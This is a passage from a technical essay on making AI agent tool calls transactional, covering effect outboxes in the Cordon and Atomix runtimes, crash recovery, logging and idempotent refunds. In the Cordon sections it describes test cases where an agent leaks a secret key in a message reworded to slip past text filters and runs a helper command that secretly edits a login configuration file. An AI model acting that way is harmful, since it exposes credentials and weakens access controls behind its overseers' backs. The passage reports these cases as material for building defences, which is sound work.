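An ordinary outbox doesn't help with the failed exchange, because its transaction covers only one of the several tool calls that the customer's request takes. When cancel_order commits, its RefundRequested and EmailRequested rows commit too, and the relay delivers them whatever happens later in the task. Keeping one database transaction open for the whole exchange would lock the order while the model writes its replies.

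An effect outbox holds actions that the agent has requested but the system hasn't yet approved. The system sends them if the task commits and cancels them if it fails, so a failed task's actions never reach outside services such as a card processor or mail server.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, built a runtime around such an outbox. Cordon intercepts each tool call after the model has chosen the tool and its arguments but before anything has happened. It applies local changes, such as edits to files, to a shadow copy. The agent's later reads use that copy, so the agent can build on its own edits while everyone else still has the originals. External actions go into the effect outbox. The entry for the customer's email would look like this:

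| Field | Value for the email |
|---|---|
| destination | the customer's address |
| payload | a reference to the text of the email |
| origin | a reference to the earlier results that the agent used to write it |
| authority | whether the agent may send it or needs a person's approval |
| idempotency key | an identifier for recognising a repeated send |
| release status | pending |

The origin field is needed because a message can be harmful even when every step towards it was reasonable. In Chen and colleagues' example, an agent investigating an outage reads application logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to the on-call team. Reading logs and notifying the team are both routine, but the message may reveal the key, perhaps reworded in a way that a text filter would miss. Cordon records that the message came from the summary and the summary from the logs,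 so it can check the whole chain.

### Prepare, validate, commit or abort

A task in Cordon goes through three phases:

1. **Prepare.** Cordon accepts the agent's tool calls, makes local changes in the shadow copy and adds external actions to the outbox without sending them.
2. **Validate.** It checks the local changes, the waiting actions, their origins and the agent's authority together.
3. **Commit or abort.** If the task is valid, Cordon moves the local changes into the real workspace and releases the approved actions. Otherwise it discards the changes, cancels the actions and keeps a record of both.

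Chen and colleagues write the condition for committing a task T as:

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

Cₜ stands for the constraints at commit, namely the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy. E is the set of external actions, and W and D are the local writes and deletions. A task may commit only if it satisfies the current constraints, all its external actions are still waiting, and Cordon can still undo its local changes. Because the constraints include the user's current intent, a customer who writes "actually, keep the order" before validation can still stop the refund.

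When a task commits, Cordon can move all the local changes into place together, but it has to release external actions separately and track the status of each. Before starting the commit, it writes a manifest that lists the changes and the pending actions, and it uses this manifest to recover from a crash.

The prototype's shadow copy covers files and some configuration settings, but not rows in a database shared with other programs. To hold the cancellation of order 4417, the shop would have to put it in the effect outbox too. If the agent looked up the order before the task committed, it would still see "paid", as can happen with listen-to-yourself.

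### Cordon's 45 workflows

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows in which the agent's steps add up to a policy violation. Without any defence, the agent committed the violation in all 45. Adapted versions of existing defences, such as prompt guards, sandboxes and output filters, stopped 14 in time, missed 26 and detected 5 only after the damage. Cordon stopped all 45. In one case, the agent ran a routine-looking helper command that secretly added a line to a sensitive login configuration file. Cordon ran the command against the shadow copy, found the write there and blocked it.

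The perfect score deserves some caution. Chen and colleagues built the suite and adapted the competing defences themselves. The suite crosses nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of task-level risk. Three of the five risks involve local writes or deletions, so only 18 of the 45 workflows test whether Cordon holds back an outgoing action. Every workflow contains a violation, so a runtime that blocked everything would also have scored 45.

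To check for that, they ran Cordon on parts of two standard benchmarks with harmless tasks. On one, the agent completed 90% of the tasks with Cordon and 87.5% without it. On the other, it completed every task either way. So Cordon doesn't block everything, but these tests don't show how often it would stop a legitimate refund.

Approvals add time. On the 45 workflows, a policy that granted every approval raised the average duration from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, with 45 approval requests. A team whose reviewers are busy or asleep would wait much longer. A policy that rejected risky actions lowered the average to 23.6 seconds because it ended some tasks early.

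### Atomix holds only what it cannot undo

Waiting is sometimes worse than acting. If an agent is booking a holiday, the last seat on the flight may go to someone else while the reservation sits in an outbox. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, therefore sort effects by whether the system can undo them and whether it can delay them. Atomix is slightly older than Cordon, with a first version in February 2026 and a revision in May. It has three main classes:

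- Reversible effects, such as refundable reservations, happen immediately. If the task aborts, Atomix runs a compensating action for each, in reverse order. This class includes reservations with a cancellation fee.
- Bufferable effects, such as writes to local files, wait in a private area. Atomix applies them on commit and discards them on abort.
- Irreversible effects, such as emails, money transfers and physical actions, wait at a gate. The agent receives the reply "queued", and Atomix makes the real call only on commit.

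Each tool has an adapter, a small wrapper that declares the class and names the resources the call may read or change. An adapter takes about 17 lines of code.

Mohammadi and colleagues illustrate the classes with a holiday booking. The version here borrows its prices from Trofimov and Novikov, whose agent has a budget of 1,500 euros:

1. The agent reserves a refundable flight for 900 euros. The airline receives the request at once, and the agent gets a real booking reference.
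2. It reserves a hotel for 700 euros, which the customer can cancel for a fee of 20. This also happens at once.
3. It calls the email tool to confirm the trip. The adapter keeps the email and returns "queued".
4. The agent has finished, so Atomix runs a final check that the developer has supplied. The check adds up the prices and finds that 1,600 euros exceeds the budget.
5. Atomix aborts. It discards the email, cancels the hotel and then cancels the flight. It reports the 20-euro fee to the operator as something it couldn't undo.

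With a budget of 2,000 euros, Atomix would have accepted both reservations as final and sent the email. In Trofimov and Novikov's original example, the flight is non-refundable and the customer loses the money. The customer would also lose the money with Atomix if an adapter wrongly marked such a ticket as reversible.

The check in step four is up to the developer. Cordon has its own rules for validating a task, whereas Atomix tests only whether the task is complete and free of conflicts. When Mohammadi and colleagues gave Atomix 22 tasks with invalid outcomes, it committed all of them when run without a check, but none when a check was in place.

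### Sealing a task and releasing its actions

Atomix must not send the email while the agent could still add a step that fails. So the orchestrator, the program that coordinates the agents, seals the task once every outstanding call has returned or been cancelled. A sealed task can't take on new reads or effects, and Atomix aborts the task if one arrives.

A sealed task may still conflict with another agent's work. To put competing work in order, Atomix gives it ascending numbers called epochs. Each resource, such as a hotel reservation, has a frontier, an epoch before which all work on that resource has finished. For a sealed task T, let R(T) be the set of resources it has read or may change, and e(T) the highest epoch among its reads and effects. Atomix commits T only when:

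frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every r in R(T)

Suppose task A, at epoch 12, is changing the dates of a hotel reservation. Task B, at epoch 15, has read the old dates and queued an email that contains them. B is ready first, but the reservation's frontier is still 12, so the email waits. Once A finishes, the orchestrator raises the frontier to 15. If A changed the dates, B's information is out of date, so Atomix aborts B and runs it again. If A failed and left the dates unchanged, B can commit and its email goes out.

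Unrelated bookings don't wait, because each resource has its own frontier. But if A hangs, B's email stays at the gate until the orchestrator abandons A. Raising the frontier too early is more dangerous than raising it too late. When Mohammadi and colleagues made the orchestrator raise it early, tasks committed out of order in all 200 trials.

### What Atomix stopped, and what it recovered from

To test the gate, Mohammadi and colleagues used a workflow that tries to send a message and then aborts for one of five reasons, such as a failed tool or a timeout. In 500 such runs, Atomix sent no messages. In another 500 runs where the message was valid, it sent every one. Without any protection, all 500 messages from the aborted runs were sent. Sagas, which compensate afterwards, allowed 400. Checkpoint replay, which restores the agent's saved state and runs it again, allowed 200.

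Two other methods also had no leaks, after the team had written special handling for the email tool. One requires each tool to have try, confirm and cancel steps, and the other combines locks with a write-ahead log. Atomix was no safer than these two in this test. Its advantage over them was that it needed less code per tool, 17 lines against roughly 50 for the first and 30 for the second.

The gate works only if the adapter labels the action correctly. In a version that misclassified the email, 300 of the 500 invalid messages were sent. *SPECMEM* (2026), which runs predicted tool calls early to save time, also depends on correct labels. In simulated streams of 400 calls, running every accepted prediction led to 124 wrong irreversible actions. A gate based on each tool's declared side effects reduced that to zero, but the simulation assumed that the declarations were right.

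A shop that uses other companies' tools can't count on such labels. Trofimov and Novikov surveyed 98,291 tools offered through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Only 12.9% had an applicable label for destructive operations, and the standard has no label for whether an action can be delayed or compensated. The shop has to classify each tool itself, and should treat an unfamiliar tool's actions as irreversible.

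A separate test measured recovery from faults. An agent using GPT-4.1 attempted 30 retail tasks from the τ-bench benchmark, with a 30% chance of a fault in each tool call. Mohammadi and colleagues counted a task as a clean success only if it left no duplicate or unwanted effects. Atomix had 17 clean successes (57%) and checkpoint replay had 16 (53%), a statistical tie. The six other methods scored between 0 and 7%.

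GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and is far behind current models. Even without faults, it completed only 60% of a smaller set of these tasks with Atomix, so the absolute scores are a poor guide to how agents perform in late 2026. The wide gap between the top two methods and the rest is more informative, though the fault rate was deliberately extreme and the alternatives were the team's own simplified versions. The top two methods tied, but they aren't interchangeable for a shop, because checkpoint replay let 200 invalid messages go out.

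### When a later step needs the result

A held call has no real result, so the agent receives only "queued". That is enough for a confirmation email, because the agent rarely needs anything from the mail server's reply. But suppose the agent has to book a courier to collect the customer's shoes and then email the tracking number. If Atomix holds the booking, the agent has no tracking number to send.

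*Concurrency without Model Changes* (2026), a paper on slow tools, offers a partial answer. The model receives a placeholder for each unfinished call and waits only when a later step depends on the real value. This works because the tool is already running. With a held call, an agent waiting for the real value would wait forever, because the courier receives the booking only after the task commits, and the task can't commit until the agent has finished.

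The shop could split the work and commit the courier booking before the agent writes the email. The booking and the email would then no longer succeed or fail together, which is acceptable here because a late email does little harm. Mohammadi and colleagues advise making each transaction the smallest piece of work whose effects have to settle together, which is usually more than one call but less than a long workflow.

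A cleaner solution needs the courier's cooperation. Trofimov and Novikov suggest quotes, which give the agent a price without booking anything, and provisional holds that expire automatically. In *Tracking State Footprints*, Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2026) want outside services to treat an agent's writes either as tentative until confirmed or as changes that a later action can compensate for. The courier could then issue a tracking number for a tentative booking. Mraz and colleagues leave open how long a service should keep such a booking, because an agent's task can run for hours and an early expiry would ruin legitimate work.

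Some actions can't wait. Trofimov and Novikov point out that an agent negotiating a price with a supplier has to send an offer to learn how the supplier reacts. Holding the offer until the negotiation ends would prevent the negotiation from starting.

The harness should also tell the agent what happened to a queued action. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) describes a harness that handles slow tools by returning an interim reply with a job ID, then sending the result later in a separate message with the same ID. A shop could do this for held refunds, so that if the card processor refuses one after the task has committed, the agent can correct what it told the customer.

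Holding an action also leaves more time for the facts it depends on to change. If the exchange has to wait overnight for the customer's reply, the refund waits too, and the warehouse may ship order 4417 in the meantime. Atomix's check for out-of-date reads won't detect the shipment if the warehouse program runs outside Atomix, because only Atomix's own commits update the version numbers it compares. The shop would have to check that the order is still unshipped just before releasing the refund.

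### Several irreversible actions in one task

If the exchange succeeds, Atomix may have both a payment and an email to release, and it has to release them one at a time. Suppose the card processor pays the customer and then the mail server fails. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records a partial commit that lists which actions went out and which didn't.

Trofimov and Novikov argue that no runtime can avoid this in general while the tools accept only ordinary calls. Declaring the task committed would leave a required email unsent, and aborting it would leave a payment that nobody can undo. The tools would have to support a prepare step, as in 2PC, which mail servers do not offer.

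The order of requests still matters because Atomix releases actions in the order of their epochs. The agent should request the payment before the email, so that if a failure occurs between the two, the customer gets the money without an email rather than an email about money that never arrives.

### Sending at once and compensating later

*AtomicFaaS* (2026) sends outgoing calls from serverless functions immediately instead of holding them, so the function gets a real result. Serverless functions are short programs that a cloud provider runs on demand. Before sending each call, AtomicFaaS records it in a log outside the function. If the function fails or crashes, a separate component reads the log and compensates for the calls in reverse order, following a catalogue of rules.

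This avoids the missing tracking number, but every action needs a compensation that works. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) calls compensation useful but weaker than prevention for irreversible payments, messages and disclosures. Compensation also can't reverse what other people have done in response to the original action. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of a supplier who acts on an offer before the sender withdraws it.

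Atomix has the same weakness with effects that it classes as reversible, because outsiders can see them before the task commits. If the shop declared the cancellation of order 4417 reversible, the warehouse could sell the shoes to someone else before the exchange failed. Atomix would then set the order back to "paid" even though the shoes had been sold. When a shop classifies an action for Atomix, it should therefore consider both whether its own software can reverse the change and what others may do once they see it.

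### Log entries for held and immediate actions

The system sends each held action from its entry in a durable outbox, so it can't send one without an entry. As with intention records, this covers only calls that pass through the runtime.

Actions that go out immediately should be logged before they run. In Mohammadi and colleagues' published algorithm, a reversible tool runs first and Atomix records its effect afterwards. If the process died in between, the hotel reservation would exist without an entry, and Atomix would have no record from which to cancel it. The database adapter in their crash tests writes a pending entry before it acts, and adapters for outside services should do the same. *AtomicFaaS* records every call first, but it discards the entries when the function succeeds, so an auditor would have to copy them elsewhere before then.

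An effect outbox also contains entries for actions that never happened, so a program that counts refunds has to filter by status. An entry for a cancelled email isn't a phantom event as long as its status is correct. But the status can be wrong for a time, because Cordon can mark an email as sent only after the mail server accepts it.

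## What the log can show after a crash

Intention logs and effect outboxes both contain entries for actions that haven't happened yet. Agent systems differ in whether they treat such an entry as a record that the action happened. Balakrishnan and colleagues define consistency in LogAct as the environment matching the committed intentions, so each committed intention counts as an action the agent carried out. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that stores the attempt and its outcome separately and leaves the outcome open until there is evidence for it.

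The difference matters as soon as someone counts. Suppose the shop's log has 1,000 intentions to refund a customer. Of these, 990 have a result showing success, 6 have a refusal and 4 have no result. The shop made at least 990 refunds and at most 994, provided it sent no request twice. In general, with r successful results and u intentions that have no result:

r ≤ refunds made ≤ r + u

The four open entries are useful despite the uncertainty, because if the shop stored only results, its log would have 996 entries and no sign that anything was missing.

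### Five places to crash during one refund

To refund order 4417, the shop's program stores an intention to return 60 to the customer's card, sends the request to the card processor, receives the reply and stores the result. The table shows what a crash at each point leaves behind.

| When the program crashes | Log entries for the refund | Customer's money | Correct next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before storing the intention | none | not refunded | start the refund |
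| After storing the intention, before sending | intention | not refunded | send the request |
| After sending, before the reply arrives | intention | refunded, refused or still in progress | depends on what the processor did |
| After the reply arrives, before storing the result | intention | refunded or refused | store the result |
| After storing the result | intention and result | as the result states | continue the task |

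Every crash between the two log writes leaves the same log, an intention without a result. A program that restarts with only this log has to respond to all of these crashes the same way, and no single response is right for all of them. If it sends the request, a customer who already has the 60 may receive another 60. If it doesn't, a customer whose request never left the shop gets nothing.

This is another dual write, this time between the shop and the card processor. The processor makes one write when it pays the customer, the shop makes the other when it stores the result, and no transaction covers both.

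Extra entries can reduce this uncertainty. For example, the program can store a "sending" entry just before it contacts the processor. If the log then has an intention but no "sending" entry, the request never went out, and the restarted program can safely send it. But if the program crashes right after storing "sending", the outcome is as uncertain as before. A "sent" entry stored after the request goes out helps less, because the program may crash before storing it, so a missing "sent" entry doesn't show whether the request went out.

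### Gray's real actions and the output commit problem

Database researchers described this limit decades before AI agents. Gray illustrated it with the myth of Theseus, who unwound a ball of string as he entered the Labyrinth and followed it back out. The string served as a log that let him undo his route, but it couldn't bring the Minotaur he had killed back to life. In an interview with Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, Gray gave more modern examples of these "real actions", which a log can't undo, such as drilling a hole in metal and firing a missile.

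Gray's 1981 paper also dealt with a crash that occurs while the system is working through its list of deferred real actions. Each action has a sequence number, so after the crash the recovery program can go through the list again and discard any action that has already happened. This works only if the receiver records the last number it handled. A cash dispenser can be built to do that, but a plain request to refund 60 contains no sequence number to record.

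Research on rollback recovery, which restores crashed programs to an earlier saved state, calls this the output commit problem. Elnozahy and colleagues, who credit the term to Strom and Yemini's 1985 work, represent everything outside the system as a single "outside world process". This process never fails, but it can't roll back, keep any state or help with recovery. Before sending an output, a system must therefore ensure that it can restore the state that produced it.

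For an agent, that state includes the model's reply. Suppose the harness sends a refund and crashes before saving the reply that requested it. After the restart, it calls the model again, and the new reply issues store credit instead. The customer ends up with both, and the restored conversation has no record of the refund.

Inputs need similar care because the outside world may not be able to repeat them. According to Elnozahy and colleagues, systems commonly store each incoming message before the program processes it. The card processor's reply is one such message, and storing it immediately shortens the time in which a crash can lose it.

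Their model is too pessimistic about a card processor, which keeps its own record of every refund and usually lets the shop look it up. It fits much better for an email that has already reached a customer's inbox. So how well the shop can recover from an unknown outcome depends largely on who received the request.

### How each system restarts

L3M has no special recovery procedure. When its process restarts, it closes whatever the dead process left open, as it would after an interruption, and carries on. *L3M* states that this recovers the conversation. It doesn't establish what happened in outside systems, so the provider has to reconcile an unfinished call or accept a repeat safely. The harness should tell the model that the call's outcome is unknown, because the model might otherwise assume that an interrupted refund never happened.

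LogAct gives the model a larger part in recovery. Its Executor, the component that runs actions, aims for at-most-once execution and doesn't automatically repeat an intention after a crash. For order 4417, recovery could go as follows:

1. The restarted Executor appends a special result entry to the log.
2. The Driver passes that entry to the model.
3. The model proposes new intentions, such as reading the log and asking the card processor about the refund.
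4. The Voters check these intentions, and the Executor runs the approved ones and logs the results.
5. The model uses those results to propose finishing the work, reversing it or leaving it alone.

Recovery actions thus go through the same checks as any other action. The log also now contains the processor's response, which is the evidence it lacked.

A LogAct agent normally has only one intention in progress, so a crash leaves at most one to investigate. But that intention may be a Python program that issues 200 refunds in a loop, and the crash could have come after any of them.

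The old Executor may also have frozen rather than crashed. Suppose the new one checks order 4417 with the processor, finds no refund and sends a refund request. The old one then resumes and sends its own. Balakrishnan and colleagues require the new Executor to cut the old one off from outside services, unless those services can tolerate duplicates. The shop could revoke the old process's access key, but that wouldn't stop a request already sent.

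They also acknowledge that model-led recovery can't guarantee a clean result, because the model may misread the evidence or the evidence may be out of date. In Li's simulations, agents duplicated actions much more often when the state they read back lagged behind.

Cordon instead follows a fixed rule for each state that it stored before the crash:

| Stored state of the task | What Cordon does after restarting |
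|---|---|
| Prepared, with no record that anything ran | aborts the task |
| Executing, with a partial record of what ran | leaves the task for a person to review |
| Validating | validates the task again |
| Ready to commit, with a manifest | completes the local changes if the files still match the manifest, and otherwise rolls them back |
| Committed, aborted or rolled back | leaves the task as it is, apart from unfinished outbox entries |

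A person has to review a partly executed task because Cordon can't prove how far a command got. Outgoing actions that were pending or cancelled keep that status. Cordon resends a dispatched action only if there is evidence that the first attempt didn't complete. Otherwise, it marks the action for audit or compensation and keeps the destination, the origin of the data, the agent's authority and the last known status.

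These rules protect the customer only if Cordon marks the refund as dispatched before sending it. If Cordon marked it afterwards, a crash between the two steps would leave the entry as "ready", and the restarted system would treat the sent refund as unsent. Chen and colleagues don't specify the order. They rely on idempotency keys to prevent duplicates during recovery.

In Zhang's Agent libOS, a timeout, a missing reply or a dead process never counts as proof that an action didn't happen. If the runtime can confirm that sending never began, it drops the attempt and restores any single-use permission reserved for it. Otherwise it records the outcome as unknown and treats the permission as used, so an employee's approval for one refund of 60 can't authorise a second attempt. The task doesn't continue automatically while the outcome is unknown.

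That is a sensible default for refunds, because a customer who is still waiting will probably complain, while one who was paid twice may not. It would be excessive for a routine message to the warehouse, where a duplicate does less harm than a task that stays blocked all night. LogAct's approach works better for code that a model has just written. A shop could use both, with fixed rules for payments and model-led recovery for work on its own files.

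### LogAct's interrupted file job

To test recovery, Balakrishnan and colleagues asked an agent to compute a checksum, a short value derived from a folder's contents, for each of 2,000 folders. They repeated the job until the eighth run exceeded its time limit, then killed the worker. They gave a recovery agent the worker's logged intentions and told it to redo the last one, preferably without repeating finished work, and to fix any obvious cause of slowness.

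The recovery agent opened the output file and found checksums for 1,184 folders, leaving 816 to process. After 31 seconds of inspection, which included writing and testing new code, it processed them in 0.36 seconds.

The paper describes the new code as 290 times faster. The worker had taken 155 seconds to process its 1,184 folders, so the other 816 would have taken about 107 seconds at that rate. The original code listed every file in each directory tree on a network drive and sorted the list before doing anything else. The replacement used a quicker way of reading directories. Logging didn't make the code faster, but it preserved the slow code for the recovery agent to examine.

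The log didn't show how far the worker had got, either. It held one intention for the whole loop, and the agent learned from the output file that 1,184 folders were finished. Balakrishnan and colleagues report that the final file was complete, but they don't say whether the old and new code gave the same checksum for the same folder. This is worth checking because the file combines results from both.

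This was a single run, and the case was easy because computing a checksum twice does no harm and the output file listed the completed work. If the loop had been issuing refunds, a repeated step could have cost the shop money, and the agent would have needed the card processor's records to find out where it stopped.

### Cordon's rollback tests

Chen and colleagues tested rollback in 15 trials, using five scripted failures and no model calls. In each trial, a program carried out a bad step, undid it and checked whether the work could resume. Cordon's median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds, and all 15 checks passed.

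They compared it with Git, the version-control tool that programmers use to track changes to files:

| Method | Median rollback | Median time including the failed step and the check | Differences left behind (median) | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 178.95 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 100.12 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 100.38 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
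| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 111.47 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Restoring or resetting the files didn't remove items that Git wasn't tracking. Adding a clean-up step removed most of these items but didn't restore changed file permissions, which caused the remaining failures. Cordon had the fastest rollback but was slowest over the whole sequence, because it does more work beforehand to record and separate the changes.

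For an agent that edits files, 179 milliseconds is a short time to spend on a reliable undo. But these trials covered only local state that Cordon could discard, so they don't show how well it handles a refund request that may already have reached another company.

### Effects in a different order from their records

Even a log with a result for every action can give the wrong order of events. Many models can request several tools in one reply, and some frameworks run those tools at the same time. Suppose the agent requests a refund and then an email confirming that the money has been paid. The email takes one second and the refund takes three, so the customer receives the confirmation before the refund finishes. If the processor then refuses the refund, the confirmation is false.

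Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, uses the term "tool-effect reordering" for when an operation issues at least two effects in one order and they take place in another. Khan reproduced it in LangGraph's ToolNode, a component that runs the tools a model requests. ToolNode starts the calls together, waits for them all, and returns the results in the order of the requests, whatever order the calls finished in.

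The test gave models five tools for launching a service. The correct order was to create a database, set up its structure, load the initial data, build a search index and then send live traffic to the database. GPT-4o mini requested several tools at once in all 30 turns, and the effects occurred out of order in 22 of them. Llama 3.2 requested several at once in 3 of 30 turns, and the effects occurred out of order in 2 of those. Claude Haiku 4.5 requested one tool at a time in all 60 turns, so the problem never arose. In some runs, the simulated traffic went to a database that didn't exist yet.

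In all 33 turns with several requests, the conversation record listed the results in the order of the requests, even though the effects happened in a different order in 24 of them. An investigator who read only that record would have missed the reordering. When Khan ran the same requests one at a time, the effects were no longer reordered.

The tools were simulated, with artificial delays, and the models are well behind the best available in late 2026, so the percentages don't indicate how often this happens in practice. The experiment does show that the fault exists in the framework's code and that the transcript may not show it. Whether the fault is triggered depends on how the model tends to behave, which may change when a team upgrades to a new version.

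Running dependent actions in sequence also makes a crash easier to investigate. If the shop sends the email only after it has stored a successful refund result, a crash can't leave both outcomes unknown. If it starts the refund and the email together, one, both or neither may have happened before the crash.

When actions have to overlap, the log should record when each request left and when each reply arrived. If the refund's reply arrived before the email request left, the refund came first. If the two intervals overlap, the shop's times don't show which action came first, and an investigator needs the times recorded by the card processor and the mail server.

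### Settling an unknown outcome

The quickest way to find out whether a refund went through is usually to ask the card processor. To look it up, the shop needs an identifier that it included in the original request and stored with the intention. Searching by card and amount isn't enough, because the same customer may have received another refund of 60 that week.

If the processor reports that it paid or refused the refund, the shop can store that as the missing result. "Not found" is harder to interpret, because the original request may still be on its way or the search may be using an outdated copy of the data. Before treating "not found" as proof that no refund happened, the shop needs the processor's assurance that it can no longer carry out the original request.

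Agent libOS makes such a query only if the developer has defined a reconciliation procedure for that provider. Zhang allows the procedure to settle the outcome with a stable receipt from the provider or another narrowly defined observation, but not with the model's inference that the refund probably went through.

The shop can also reconcile in bulk by comparing its log with the processor's complete list of refunds for a day. A refund on the list confirms that the matching intention was carried out. Once the processor has finished reporting for that period, an intention with no matching refund probably failed. The comparison can also uncover a refund that has no intention in the log, perhaps because an employee or a script made it outside the harness, which a query about call-5 would not find. However, the list may not be available until the next day.

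Some receivers offer neither a search nor a list, so a person has to find out what happened. Gray accepted this in 1981 and suggested that, if all else failed, the system could send someone the message "Help, I can't handle this". He also wanted users to be able to see in the log what the system had done and what remained.

For order 4417, an employee might call the processor or ask the customer to check a bank statement. They would need the amount, the card, the time and identifier of the request, and the results of any earlier checks. The finding should go into the log as a new entry, with its evidence and a reference to the original intention. Until then, the agent should tell the customer that the refund is unconfirmed.

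## Preventing an action from being carried out twice

An unknown outcome matters much less if the receiver ignores repeats. If the card processor can recognise a second request for the same refund, the shop can send the request again, and the customer gets 60 once, whether or not the first request arrived. To recognise a repeat, the receiver needs an identifier that is the same on every attempt. An event uses the id from its outbox row, and a request to an outside service uses an idempotency key, which the sender generates and the receiver stores.

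### Why a relay sends some events twice

If a relay crashes after sending an event but before recording that it was sent, it will send the event again. Recording first would avoid these duplicates, but a crash before sending would then lose the event. At-least-once delivery therefore requires the relay to send first, even though this can cause duplicates.

Duplicates also occur without a crash. If the broker stores an event but its acknowledgement is lost, the relay sends the event again, just as it would if the event had never arrived. Particular Software tells users of its outbox to expect occasional duplicates, especially when the connection to the broker is unreliable.

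A repeated cancellation is harmless, but a second copy of a CreditGranted event would make the shop's accounting program add the same 30 to a customer's total twice.

### A table of processed events

Richardson's solution, in *Pattern: Idempotent Consumer*, is for the subscriber to store the id of each event in the same transaction as the work:

```sql
BEGIN;

INSERT INTO processed_messages (subscriber_id, message_id)
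VALUES ('accounting', :event_id);
-- Fails if this subscriber has already processed the event.

UPDATE credit_totals
   SET total = total + 30
 WHERE customer_id = 902;

COMMIT;
```

The two columns in the insert form the table's primary key, so the database rejects a second copy. The program then rolls back and ignores the event. If the insert and the credit were in separate transactions, a crash between them could lose the credit or add it twice. Developers often call such a table an inbox, especially if it also holds the events themselves.

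A saved Kafka offset, like the one the updater keeps in listen-to-yourself, detects when Kafka delivers one stored event twice. It doesn't replace this table, because when the relay publishes an event twice, Kafka stores two copies at different offsets, and only the id shows that they are the same event.

The difficulty is deciding how long to keep the ids. At ten events a second, the table gains about 315 million rows a year. If the shop deletes ids after a week and an administrator then restarts the relay from a position older than that, the accounting program will process old credits again. Morling points out in *On Idempotency Keys* (morling.dev) that neither the sender nor the receiver would notice. He suggests identifiers that contain a timestamp, such as version 7 UUIDs. The receiver can then refuse a very old event and alert the sender, although it still can't tell whether the event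 is a repeat.

### A watermark from the database log

If identifiers always increase, the receiver can store just the highest one it has processed, known as a watermark, and ignore any event at or below it. It has to update the watermark in the same transaction as the work.

Morling uses positions in the database's own log as identifiers, which a CDC relay already reads. In PostgreSQL, each identifier consists of the position of the transaction's commit entry followed by the position of the event itself. Later commits have higher positions, and so do later events within a transaction, so the identifiers increase in the order the relay reads the events. Outbox row numbers aren't suitable because row 42 can commit before row 41, and the receiver would then discard row 41 as a duplicate.

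A watermark takes almost no space but works only if events arrive in order. The polling relay in the Go tutorial retries a rejected event while sending newer ones, so a receiver with a watermark would discard the retried event. A receiver that reads several partitions needs one watermark for each. Failover is also a risk, because a standby that lagged behind may reuse log positions that the receiver has already passed. Morling thinks that for many systems it is good enough to use random ids and have the receiver delete them after a while.

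### One key for every attempt at a refund

The program that issues refunds can't use either method alone, because the card processor's payment isn't part of its database transaction. The processor has to recognise the repeat itself, so the program passes on the id from the outbox:

1. The cancel_order tool inserts RefundRequested into the outbox with a new random id, in the same transaction as the cancellation.
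2. The relay delivers the event, perhaps twice, with the id in its header.
3. The refund program sends the refund request, using that id as the idempotency key.
4. If it receives no reply, or crashes and restarts, it sends the same request with the same key.
5. It stores the processor's reply under the same id.

The shop saved the id in its database before sending the first request, so a crash can't change it. Jarmak's general rule is that a retry reuses the identity of the effect, while new work gets a new key. If the shop later refunds the delivery fee too, that refund needs its own outbox row and id. A key made from the order number would block the second refund because it would match the key of the first.

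Stripe, a payment processor, accepts idempotency keys on every request that creates or changes something through version 1 of its API. According to *Idempotent requests*, Stripe saves the first response, returns it for later requests with the same key, and rejects a repeated key if the parameters have changed. Stripe's client libraries can generate keys automatically. But Stripe's *Advanced error handling* advises developers to store their own key if retries may span separate calls or a restart, as an agent's retries often do.

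Stripe may delete the key after 24 hours, and a later request with the same key then counts as new. Suppose the refund program sends a request on Friday evening, loses the reply, and stays down until Monday. Retrying with the original key could then pay the customer twice. The program should store the time of its first attempt and, once 24 hours have passed, look up the refund instead of retrying. Stripe warns against retrying at that point with either the old key or a new one. Checkout.com, another payment company, also accepts keys for refunds and deletes them after 24 hours by default, according to the *Idempotency* page of its documentation.

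Server errors are a second exception. Version 1 of Stripe's API also saves a response with status 500, meaning an internal error, and returns it on every retry, even though the refund may have gone through. Retrying with a new key could issue a second refund, so the shop has to look up whether the first one went through. Version 2 tries to finish the failed work when a retry arrives, and its window is 30 days.

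The key from the outbox prevents duplicates when the relay or the refund program retries. It doesn't prevent them when a model calls a tool again, because each call inserts a new row with a new id. For `cancel_order`, the condition `status = 'paid'` stops the second call from taking effect. A tool that grants store credit has no such condition, so a second call can grant the credit again.

### Model, harness or receiver

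Researchers disagree about which component should prevent these duplicates. The model could check the outcome of a call before repeating it, the harness could do this check, or the receiving service could make repeated calls harmless.

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues put the check in the harness, using a wrapper that reads the outside system after an ambiguous error and repeats the call only if the effect is missing. In tests with a small Gemini model at the highest fault rate, the wrapper reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% on one simulated task and from 76% to 20% on the other. In a separate comparison, retrying without checking produced duplicates in 42% of runs, checking before retrying in 28%, and checking without ever retrying in about 20%.

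Li, a Microsoft researcher, built the LIMBO benchmark to compare the three answers, and used it for the simulations that showed how lagging reads mislead agents. LIMBO's six services are social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Agents carry out twelve kinds of task, such as charging several customers and then emailing the finance team, and LIMBO causes a fault at a chosen write. It counts an action that happened twice as a duplicate even if the agent later reversed one copy.

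The study covers 25,930 episodes across nine models, three production harnesses (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI) and a minimal harness. In eight of its twelve fault modes, the reply doesn't show what happened. The other four are plain errors, such as an outage, where nothing took effect.

### Why checking first is not enough

Li's first proposition concerns a write that isn't safe to repeat and accepts no key. Suppose the shop asks for a partial refund, and the request times out at t₀. The request may never execute (the "absent" world), or it may execute at t₀ + δ (the "late" world). The shop can look up refunds, but each appears only after a lag λ.

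Take any policy that acts only on what it observes and always completes the task in the absent world within a time T. According to the proposition, this policy produces a duplicate in the late world whenever δ > T + λ. The proof has four steps:

1. In the absent world, only a second request can complete the refund. The policy must therefore send one at some time tᵣ, no later than t₀ + T.
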